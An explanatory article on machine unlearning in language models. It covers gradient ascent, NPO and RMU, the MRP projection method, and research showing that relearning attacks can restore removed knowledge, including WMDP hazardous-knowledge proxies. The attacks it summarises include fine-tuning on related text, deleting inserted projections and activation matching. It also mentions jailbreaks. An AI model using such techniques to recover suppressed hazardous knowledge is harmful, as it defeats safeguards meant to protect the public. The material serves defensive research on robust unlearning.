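# Making unlearning irreversible in a language model's hidden states, and testing whether it resists relearning

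## How unlearning works and why forgotten knowledge comes back

Machine unlearning means trying to remove chosen knowledge from a model without retraining it from the beginning. The text used to train large language models contains personal data that someone may later have a legal right to have deleted, copyrighted books that a model can recite, and technical material that could help a person build a weapon. Retraining on a cleaned corpus would solve the problem, but it costs about as much as the first training run, so developers look for quicker ways to correct the finished model. After many of these corrections, a brief round of further training brings the knowledge back. Some researchers try to prevent this by transforming the model's internal activations in a way that is meant to be irreversible.

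### Hidden states and fine-tuning

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can come to carry what "it" refers to. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each token's vector separately, and much of a model's factual knowledge appears to sit in its weights. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something to add to it:

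$$a^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = a^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(a^{(\ell)}\big)$$

These formulas leave out some rescaling steps. The vector $h^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state at layer $\ell$, and the running sum that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are then converted into probabilities. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, whatever an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

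Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small dataset. At each step, an optimiser measures a loss, a number for how badly the model does, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Full fine-tuning moves every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Defenders use LoRA to unlearn on modest hardware, and attackers can use it to restore the forgotten knowledge.

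### Forget sets, retain sets and the usual test beds

An unlearning problem starts from two collections of text. The forget set $D_f$ holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set $D_r$ holds data on which the model should go on performing well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the goal as imitation: after unlearning, the model should behave like one that had trained on the retain set alone. Four test sets recur in this literature:

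- ScienceQA is a collection of about 21,000 multiple-choice questions from school science curricula, which researchers can split by subject into things to forget and things to keep.
- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry.
- TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 20 question-answer pairs on each of 200 invented authors, so no model can have met the facts before the experimenter teaches them.
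- MUSE checks unlearning of news articles and Harry Potter books on six criteria, among them verbatim recall, privacy leakage and general usefulness.

### Three ways to make a model forget

The oldest recipe for language models is gradient ascent (GA). Ordinary training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set, by minimising

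$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The logarithm in the loss has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of an answer from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss exactly as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand, so the optimiser keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The model's usefulness drops towards zero and it outputs gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. When they had a model unlearn 1% of the TOFU dataset, gradient ascent did best at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply.

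Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps the rejected answer and drops the preferred one. With $\pi_0$ for the model before unlearning and $\beta$ for a positive constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

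Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient, with each example multiplied by a weight

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta + \pi_0(y|x)^\beta}$$

At the start $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_0$ and $w$ is 1. Once the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, $w$ is about 0.18 (taking $\beta = 1$), and it keeps shrinking, so forgotten examples have less and less effect on training. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Both losses are usually combined with a retain term, the ordinary training loss on $D_r$. With that term, NPO was the only method they tried that could forget 10% of TOFU and leave the model largely usable. They counted the data as forgotten if a statistical test on the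 model's outputs, which does not measure hidden states, could not distinguish the model from one trained without the forget set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published together with the questions, works on hidden states directly. The developer picks a layer $\ell$, draws one random vector $u$ of length 1, and fixes a scale $c$. Training then minimises

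$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|h^{(\ell)}_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|h^{(\ell)}_\theta(x) - h^{(\ell)}_{0}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h_0$ is the hidden state in the original model. The left-hand term drags the hidden states of forget text towards the same meaningless point. The right-hand term, with weight $\alpha$, holds the hidden states of retain text where they were.

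*Understanding the Effects of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, 2025) explains why this ruins the answers. If training succeeds, the layers above $\ell$ receive nearly the same vector, $cu$ plus a little noise, whatever the forget text was about. They have almost nothing to compute an answer from, so their scores for the next token are lower and flatter. A larger $c$ removes more of the target knowledge but also more general knowledge. With $c = 6.5$ in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 on, where the hidden states were already longer than $c$ and did not move.

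Dang's account also explains why RMU resists prompt attacks well. A common attack uses gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model give a forbidden answer. With RMU, these gradients are close to zero because changing the prompt barely changes what the upper layers receive, but an attacker who can change the weights does not need them.

### Relearning from text that does not contain the answers

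In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes an unlearned model to recover the removed knowledge. If the fine-tuning text contains the answers, a successful attack proves little, because even a model that had never known them would learn them from the text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) therefore use fine-tuning text that is related to the test questions but does not answer them. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, either on downloaded weights or through a paid fine-tuning service, but has neither the original model nor the whole forget set.

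For the TOFU test, the researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on the full dataset, then used gradient ascent to unlearn the 200 question-answer pairs about ten of the dataset's authors. The relearning text named one book by each of the ten, and the test asked for their other books. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen TOFU on the same relearning text, and it produced none of the missing titles, however long it was trained. The unlearned model produced them for 10% of the authors after 15 steps of relearning, 40% after 30 and 20% after 60. The rate fell by step 60 because the model overfit and began to repeat the relearning text, so a test at only one training length can easily miss a recovery. When the original unlearning was lighter, the success rate rose above 70%.

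In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat memorise paragraphs from a Harry Potter novel and scored its completions by their overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.84 before unlearning and 0.19 after gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on general facts about the main characters, with no sentence from the novel, raised the score to 0.78. When the model had been unlearned with NPO instead, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 0.03 to 0.72. A model that had never memorised the passages scored about 0.14 with or without fine-tuning on these facts.

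A neighbouring fact can help restore a forgotten one because, as Hu and colleagues point out, these losses lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it but leave the association between one part of a text and another in place. They tested this with lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on passages that broke off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared. If the pair had occurred seven times in each original list, 17 steps of fine-tuning brought it back in every test. With three occurrences the rate was 23%, and with one it was zero. So relearning from related text recovers only what the original training had tied firmly to something the attacker can supply. An isolated fact may resist this attack but remain open to one that uses a part of the forget set closer to it.

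WMDP is the case closest to the safety concern. Hu and colleagues wrote general background paragraphs from public articles related to 15 of the questions, removed anything that contained an answer, and fine-tuned the models on the remaining text for one or two passes. GPT-4 graded free-form answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 5.92 and Llama-3-8b scored 3.69.

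| Unlearning method | Zephyr: unlearned | Zephyr: relearned | Llama-3-8b: unlearned | Llama-3-8b: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 1.29 | 6.13 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original on retain text | 2.19 | 6.14 | 2.61 | 3.93 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 1.38 | 3.47 |
| SCRUB (alternates forgetting and retaining steps) | 1.06 | 5.87 | 1.06 | 3.43 |

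This evidence is weaker than the TOFU result in one respect, because there was no comparison model that lacked the hazardous knowledge from the start. The argument therefore depends on the filter having caught every answer. The relearned model also scored above the original in five of the ten cases, which suggests that the grade reflects something besides recovered knowledge, perhaps a greater readiness to answer. Still, a few background paragraphs seem unlikely to have taught the models the material from scratch. Hu and colleagues also conclude that unlearning with LoRA leaves a model easier to attack than unlearning with full fine-tuning. Their scores don't settle this, since the relearned Zephyr reached 5.2 when gradient ascent had used LoRA and 6.2 when it had used full fine-tuning.

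The results for RMU were more mixed. RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 51.8% to 30.9%, and relearning raised it to 48.1%. The model's free-form answers hardly improved after relearning (1.89 to 2.24) and mostly repeated a single token. But when the attacker knew which layer RMU had corrupted and discarded that layer's weights before fine-tuning, the free-form score rose to 4.84. Much of the knowledge had evidently survived in the network's other layers.

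Taken with the controls, this was early evidence that standard unlearning suppresses a model's outputs while the knowledge stays in its weights. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of the forget set and tested it on the remaining fifth, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest, and accuracy returned to 54.6%. Unlearning had also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 65.1% to 52.8%, a much larger drop than the three points still missing from its cybersecurity score after fine-tuning.

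A company that keeps its weights private can restrict fine-tuning or repeat the unlearning before it serves a fine-tuned model. Li and colleagues intended their method for this setting, and they state that it does not address relearning in open models. Once the weights are public, anyone can repeat the attack in private with whatever data they have, and the developer can't observe it or take the files back.

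## What irreversible forgetting can mean

A developer who publishes weights needs forgetting that outsiders cannot undo, and papers on unlearning often call such forgetting irreversible. The word covers four different claims:

- The map has no inverse: a transformation sends different hidden states to the same vector, so nothing can turn the result back into the original.
- The hidden states carry no trace of the removed knowledge.
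- The weights carry no trace of it.
- Relearning the knowledge costs as much as it costs a reference model, which never trained on the forget set.

Metamorphosis Representation Projection (MRP) inserts trained projections after selected layers, and Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, call it irreversible because a projection has no inverse. Take $P = I - Q^\top Q$, where the $k$ rows of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. For any hidden state $h$ and any list $c$ of $k$ numbers,

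$$P(h + Q^\top c) = Ph$$

Infinitely many hidden states therefore give the same result, whichever directions the rows of $Q$ contain. Even a projection along two random directions has no inverse, though it would probably remove none of the information that unlearning is meant to remove.

To say that a trace is absent takes a more careful definition, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, supply for weights. Their example is the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Call the correct answer $Y$ and imagine training the model in a world where $Y$ is 1948 and again in a world where it is 1949. An unlearning procedure $U$ removes the fact from the weights $\theta$ if and only if

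$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The weights may still differ between the two worlds, because training involves chance, but no difference may reveal the year. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

The same test works for hidden states if we replace $U(\theta)$ with the hidden state that the unlearned model computes for the question. A model computes its hidden states from its weights and the prompt, so if the weights contain no trace of $Y$, the hidden states don't either, as long as the prompt doesn't give the answer away. However, the weights can still contain a trace of $Y$ when the hidden states don't.

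### Why a missing inverse guarantees so little

A toy example shows how much the claims differ. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions, and one neuron in an MLP block takes the value 1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no. The block's output matrix writes this value into the residual stream along a direction $e_1$, where later layers read it. The developer inserts a projection that removes the component along $e_1$.

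If the block also writes the value along a second direction $e_2$, the answer is still in the hidden state after the projection, even though the map has no inverse.

If there is no second copy, the hidden states just after the projection don't contain the answers, but the neuron still computes all thousand of them from weights that the developer never changed. Someone who has the model's files can delete the projection and recover the answers without any training.

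An attacker who has to leave the projection in place can fine-tune the model on 200 of the questions. Training then has to redirect the neuron's output from $e_1$ to $e_2$ and get the later layers to read it there. This brings back all thousand answers, including the 800 the attacker never had. A reference model would learn the 200 and could only guess the rest, because it has no such neuron.

Real models don't store facts this tidily, but Deeb and Roger found the same pattern in them. They had an attacker fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then tested the model on others that nobody could infer from these. For facts learned in pretraining, unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

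A projection with no inverse can also keep all the hidden states that a model produces distinct. It merges two hidden states only if their difference lies within the span of $Q$'s rows. Wu and colleagues add two rows for each unlearning task, in a space of thousands of dimensions, so few pairs would meet this condition by accident. Ordinary transformers similarly keep prompts distinct, although their rescaling steps and many of their activation functions have no inverse. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely end in different hidden states. The proof covers models with smooth components, random starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same hidden state. Their algorithm also recovers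 the exact prompt from the hidden states of a single layer by working from left to right and trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the theorem's conditions all hold for GPT-2.

This theorem has limited bearing on unlearning. It doesn't cover a projection trained to merge particular hidden states. It also concerns the prompt, not what the model adds to it from memory, which is what unlearning tries to remove. For example, a hidden state can identify the question about the World Health Organization perfectly without containing anything about the year.

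Researchers usually check hidden states with probes, small models trained to read information out of them. A failed probe is weak evidence about the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes have low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) can still extract the knowledge. A model's answers are even weaker evidence. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) treats a model as a prediction head $g$ on top of a representation $h$, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. Changing $g$ alone can alter every answer while $h$ keeps all its information.

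Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights, because some defences work by making fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger tested one such defence, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A model that unlearning has badly damaged may also relearn slowly, because it now learns everything slowly. And removing the knowledge from the weights doesn't make relearning slow if the model has kept related skills that help it learn the missing facts.

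The amount of training needed for relearning therefore needs a baseline. If an unlearned model recovers after 50 steps, that number alone doesn't show whether the material was still in the model or had to be learned again from scratch. Ideally, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data does not bring out the forgotten content in a model retrained without it. The control in Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment was a comparison of this kind. *Erased, but Not Gone* uses a distribution of retrained models, since two training runs on the same data end with different weights. Retraining a large language model even once is usually too expensive, so researchers have to teach a small model invented facts or do without the baseline.

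### What the attacker can reach

Which of these claims a developer needs depends on what an attacker can access. With a fine-tuning service, the attacker uploads examples and the provider runs the training. The provider can keep a projection fixed, cap the number of steps and refuse suspicious data. Traces in the weights are harmless as long as no permitted training run recovers them, so the relevant claim is about how hard relearning is within the service's limits. A projection with no inverse helps most in this setting because the customer can't remove it, though training may still bypass it, as in the toy model.

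Some systems also expose hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues mention leaked caches, shared inference pipelines and interfaces that return intermediate representations. In these systems, the hidden states at every exposed layer have to be free of the forgotten information, including layers below the projection.

An attacker with the full weights can delete inserted matrices, read any layer and fine-tune for as long as their hardware allows. Only clean weights protect against all of this. Making relearning harder still helps, but it has to stay hard under the easiest attack anyone finds, and a developer can test only some attacks. In the simplified model of fine-tuning that Xiao and colleagues analyse, recovery along every direction grows with the number of steps, so a change that survives a short attack may not survive a long one. The attacker's data matters as much as their access. Wu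 and colleagues assume the attacker has text similar to the forget set but none of the forget set itself, whereas Xiao and colleagues give the attacker four fifths of it.

Finally, the attacker may have a copy of the original model. This happens when a developer publishes a model and later replaces it with an unlearned version, since the earlier files stay in circulation. Even if all four claims are true of the unlearned model, the attacker can still get the knowledge from the original.

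The original model is still useful for a stress test. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models until their MLP activations on the accessible four fifths of the forget set resembled the original's, then tested them on the remaining fifth. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, this attack raised accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original's 57.6%. With a defence that concentrates its changes in directions along which hidden states vary little, accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. Some of the recovered accuracy could come from the original's activations rather than from the unlearned weights. Running the same attack on a reference model would show how much.

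### Four regimes of forgetting

The broadest study of when forgetting can be undone is by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, which appeared in an extended version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They define reversibility by what relearning does to a score $E$ on some task. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta_u$ for the weights after unlearning and $\theta_r$ for those after relearning, forgetting is reversible if

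$$E(\theta_u) \ll E(\theta_r) \approx E(\theta_0)$$

and irreversible if

$$E(\theta_u) \approx E(\theta_r) \ll E(\theta_0)$$

They also separate catastrophic forgetting, in which the model's performance collapses across the board, from forgetting that leaves the rest of the model mostly usable. This gives four regimes:

| | The rest of the model stays usable | The whole model collapses |
|---|---|---|
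| Relearning restores performance | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Reversible, catastrophic |
| Relearning fails | Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

Developers want the lower left cell, where lasting damage is limited to the forget set. Xu and colleagues give no numerical thresholds between the regimes, because these would depend on the method and task.

Since anyone could restore a model by retraining it on everything, the study allows only a brief fine-tuning run on a small dataset. The data come from the forget set, a retain set of similar text, or an unrelated corpus. In one experiment, the researchers drew matched amounts from each source, ranging from 10% to 100% of the forget set's size.

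The main experiments trained two open models to forget data. Yi-6B was trained to forget arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, and Qwen-2.5-7B to forget mathematical problems. The six unlearning methods were gradient ascent (alone or with either of two retain terms), NPO (with and without a retain term), and training on random labels. The researchers ran some as a single request and others as a sequence of 6 to 100, at several learning rates. They also tested five more Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and four more methods, including RMU.

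### Measuring what happened inside the model

Accuracy can collapse even when little has changed inside a model, because a small change near the output can make a wrong token the most probable. Xu and colleagues therefore compare the original, unlearned and relearned models layer by layer, using four diagnostics.

Two of these rest on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the leading direction in the original model and the leading direction in the changed one. It is 1 if the direction has stayed the same and 0 if the new one is perpendicular to it. PCA shift tracks how far the average hidden state has moved within the plane of the original model's two leading directions. Averaging the length of this movement over all $L$ layers gives a single number, the mean PCA distance:

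$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\big(\Delta_1^{(i)}\big)^2 + \big(\Delta_2^{(i)}\big)^2}$$

where $\Delta_1^{(i)}$ and $\Delta_2^{(i)}$ are the movements along the two directions at layer $i$.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether inputs that had similar hidden states before unlearning still have similar ones afterwards. For $N$ inputs, the centred hidden states of each model yield an $N$ by $N$ table of similarities, $K_X$ for the original and $K_Y$ for the changed model, and

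$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X^2)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

A value near 1 means that the pattern of similarities has survived, even if the whole cloud of hidden states has rotated.

A weight's Fisher information is the average squared gradient, with respect to that weight, of the log-probability that the model gives to the correct output. It is large when a small change to the weight would change the predictions a lot. If the values fall across a layer, the predictions have become less sensitive to that layer's weights.

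### What relearning brought back

A single unlearning request left Yi-6B nearly intact. At the highest learning rate tried for single requests, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 60.3%, and relearning on the same data raised it to 76.9%. PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 throughout.

A hundred sequential unlearning requests severely damaged the model at every learning rate, but the damage was not always permanent. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, followed by relearning on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

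| Learning rate | Forget accuracy: unlearned | Forget accuracy: relearned | Retain accuracy: unlearned | Retain accuracy: relearned | PCA distance: unlearned | PCA distance: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three models had forgotten most of the material, judging by their accuracy after unlearning. Even before relearning began, the PCA distance distinguished the model that would not recover. In that model, CKA also fell close to zero in most layers, and Fisher information dropped by several orders of magnitude and stayed low, but the model had lost everything else too. Qwen-2.5-7B behaved similarly. After six requests to forget mathematics with gradient ascent, its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems,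 fell from 80.1% to zero and returned to 77.8% after relearning, but after a hundred requests it stayed at zero.

Attacks that change the weights little or not at all would have missed the recoverable cases. Xu and colleagues tested a Yi-6B model whose forget accuracy was zero with paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prefix, five examples from the forget set in the prompt, and compression of the weights to four bits. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, whereas relearning raised it to 78.2%.

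They then kept the unlearning settings the same and varied the source and amount of relearning data. The percentages in the table are accuracy on the forget set.

| Amount, relative to the forget set | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

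Training on a tenth of the forget set thus restored slightly more accuracy than training on ten times as much unrelated text. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also found that unrelated text worked, and that training on it could almost completely restore models unlearned with RMU and another method.

It is harder to tell how much of this is recovered memory. Accuracy here is a token-level score on abstracts and code, and a model that had never seen these texts would still score well above zero. Some of the jump from zero to 67.3% must therefore be general language ability coming back. The definitions cannot separate this from recovered memory, because they compare the relearned model with the original instead of with a reference model that never saw the texts. The study shows convincingly that a collapsed score is no evidence of deletion, but it gives weaker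 evidence about how much of the forget set had survived.

The diagnostics can show a large change even when no information has been removed. Adding one fixed vector to every hidden state, for example, would produce an enormous PCA shift, but subtracting the vector would undo it. Conversely, deleting a single fact might hardly change them. The distances also aren't comparable across models and methods. The Yi-6B model that recovered after relearning on a tenth of the forget set had a distance of 31.7 before relearning, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearned with NPO at a high learning rate, had a distance of 1.3 and recovered only from 20.6% to 43.6%. Xu and colleagues present drift as a predictor only for a fixed relearning budget and data source, and they claim no formal privacy guarantee.

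### The one case that seemed irreversible

None of the main experiments produced irreversible forgetting that spared the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues found something like it only when they changed both the unlearning method and the relearning attack. The new method, GA+GD+WAGLE, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and updates only the weights that most influence the result. The new attack retrained the model on half of the retain set or on unrelated text equal in size to the forget set.

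| Model and relearning data | Forget accuracy: original | Unlearned | Relearned | Retain accuracy: original | Unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, half of the retain set | 78.9% | 37.8% | 46.9% | 65.5% | 55.9% | 58.3% |
| Yi-6B, unrelated text | 78.9% | 27.8% | 31.5% | 65.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, unrelated text | 78.3% | 48.5% | 53.2% | 63.0% | 56.5% | 59.2% |
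| Llama-3-8B, unrelated text | 76.4% | 42.6% | 49.8% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 56.2% |

Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is needed because neither kind of relearning data included any of the forget set, which had restored accuracy best everywhere else. In the earlier experiment, leaving out the forget set would have made the forgetting look permanent in the Yi-6B model unlearned by plain gradient ascent. Its accuracy was below 0.1% after relearning on small samples of retain or unrelated text, but reached 67.3% after relearning on a forget-set sample of the same size.

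WAGLE may well have made a difference, since relearning on a full-sized set of unrelated text brought the gradient-ascent model to 65.7% and the WAGLE model only to 31.5%. However, the two runs used different learning rates and numbers of requests, so the comparison isn't clean. Scores on the retain set also fell by 4 to 12 points, which relearning did not restore.

With this restriction, the result describes how hard it is for an attacker with a small budget and no forget-set text to make the model relearn. That could be enough for a fine-tuning service that screens what its customers upload. It cannot show that the forgotten information is gone from the weights, and it offers little assurance for published weights, because the attacker can then choose the training data. A person's private records may be hard to obtain, but copies of a copyrighted novel are easy to find, and Hu and colleagues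 needed only public articles to get a model to answer questions about hazardous topics again.

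## How to build a projection that removes knowledge from hidden states

Unlearned knowledge can return even without an attacker, because deletion requests arrive one at a time and each round of unlearning changes weights that an earlier round adjusted. MRP, which Wu and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, addresses both this problem and relearning attacks.

### Later requests undo earlier ones

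In their motivating experiment, Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make LLaMA2-7B unlearn three school subjects from ScienceQA in turn. Unlearning biology lowered the model's accuracy on biology questions from 0.640 to 0.363. Unlearning chemistry then raised it to 0.411, and unlearning physics raised it to 0.447. Together, the two later rounds restored 30% of the lost accuracy.

Wu and colleagues explain the rebound by comparing gradients. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the biology unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $g_2$ the gradient of the chemistry one. A small training step on chemistry, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the biology loss by

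$$\mathcal{L}_1(\theta - \eta g_2) - \mathcal{L}_1(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_1, g_2\rangle$$

If the two gradients have a negative inner product, the biology loss rises and a little of the forgetting of biology is undone. After the biology round, the cosine similarity of the two gradients was negative in most layers. After the chemistry round, the biology and physics gradients conflicted even more strongly.

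Training on the retain set may also contribute. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) points out that retain steps can reinstate forgotten content. The paper adds that a later unlearning request can also push an earlier deletion further than necessary and damage the rest of the model.

Methods that change the weights can still unlearn several topics in sequence, provided they prevent interference. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a method called JensUn++ unlearned four topics one after another, lowering performance on the retain sets by 1 to 3%. Only for the last topic did much of the forget knowledge remain (12%).

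### The procedure

MRP leaves all the original weights as they are and adds rows to the matrix $Q$ of each inserted projection, one request at a time. The developer chooses the layers and starts with no rows in $Q$. For each unlearning request, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run 200 retain examples through the model and record their hidden states at each selected layer. Apply QR decomposition, which turns a list of vectors into perpendicular vectors of length 1 with the same span. The result is a basis $Q_{ret}$.
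2. Record the hidden states of 200 forget examples and delete everything that lies in the retain span: $h_p = (I - Q_{ret}^\top Q_{ret})\,h$.
3. Apply PCA to these remainders. The two leading principal components become the rows of $Q_{init}$.
4. Stack $Q_{init}$ with the rows from earlier requests, $Q_{prev}$, and apply QR decomposition to the whole stack to get $Q$.
5. Insert $P = I - Q^\top Q$ into the model and train $Q$ on forget and retain examples, with every other weight frozen. Keep the result as $Q_{prev}$ for the next request.

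Wu and colleagues trained for two epochs (passes through the data) in batches of five, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0002. For each run, they picked two layers at random and applied the projection there.

Anyone reimplementing the method has to decide where to apply the projection. Wu and colleagues' formula applies $P$ to the output of a whole layer, and therefore to everything in the residual stream, but they also describe projecting after MLP layers. Projecting only the MLP block's output would leave in place whatever earlier layers had already written along the removed directions. Even projecting the whole stream clears these directions only at that point, because later layers can write along them again.

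At inference, the model can apply the projection without building the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $P$, by computing the few numbers in $Qh$ and subtracting $Q^\top(Qh)$ from $h$. This takes almost no compute compared with the rest of the layer.

Wu and colleagues call MRP the first use of projection methods for unlearning in language models. Unlearning research more broadly had already used projections, and *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) compares seven earlier methods. One of them, FG-OrIU, also projects internal features, but in vision models.

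### Avoiding the directions that retain text uses

The retain basis protects performance on the retain set. If every row of $Q$ is perpendicular to a hidden state $h$, then $Qh = 0$ and $Ph = h$, so the projection leaves that state unchanged. For a first request, this holds exactly for the 200 recorded retain states before training begins. Other retain text is protected only to the extent that its hidden states lie in the span of those 200.

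*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) independently supports this step. Its method shifts hidden states along a forget direction while the model runs, and the study compares two ways of computing that direction. The first takes the difference between the forget and retain averages, which keeps components that both kinds of text share, including some the model needs to write fluently. The second uses a direction perpendicular to the retain average, and it was more stable for every model and forget set tested.

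The number of retain states also affects how many dimensions are left for the forget directions. With one vector per example, 200 retain examples span at most 200 of the 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B's hidden states, leaving at least 3,896. Wu and colleagues don't specify which token's hidden state they use. Recording every token of 200 passages could produce tens of thousands of vectors, which would probably span the whole space, in which case step 2 would delete the forget states entirely. The last token before the answer is a natural choice, because the model predicts the answer from that token's hidden state.

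Another solution is to keep only the main directions of the retain states. The pseudocode in Wu and colleagues' appendix seems to do this, since it builds the basis from principal components, whereas their main text uses the hidden states themselves. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a later method that projects weight updates. It uses a threshold to protect the directions in which retain states are strong, leaving the weak ones open to editing. Retain text is then only approximately protected, but there is more room to change the forget states.

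Wherever the developer sets the boundary of the protected span, updates confined to directions outside it cannot remove forget content inside it. If forget states lie entirely inside the span, no update that *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* permits can change them. MRP is less strict because it constrains only the starting directions. During training, the rows of $Q$ can turn towards the retain span if that lowers the loss, so the initial guarantee for retain text can also disappear.

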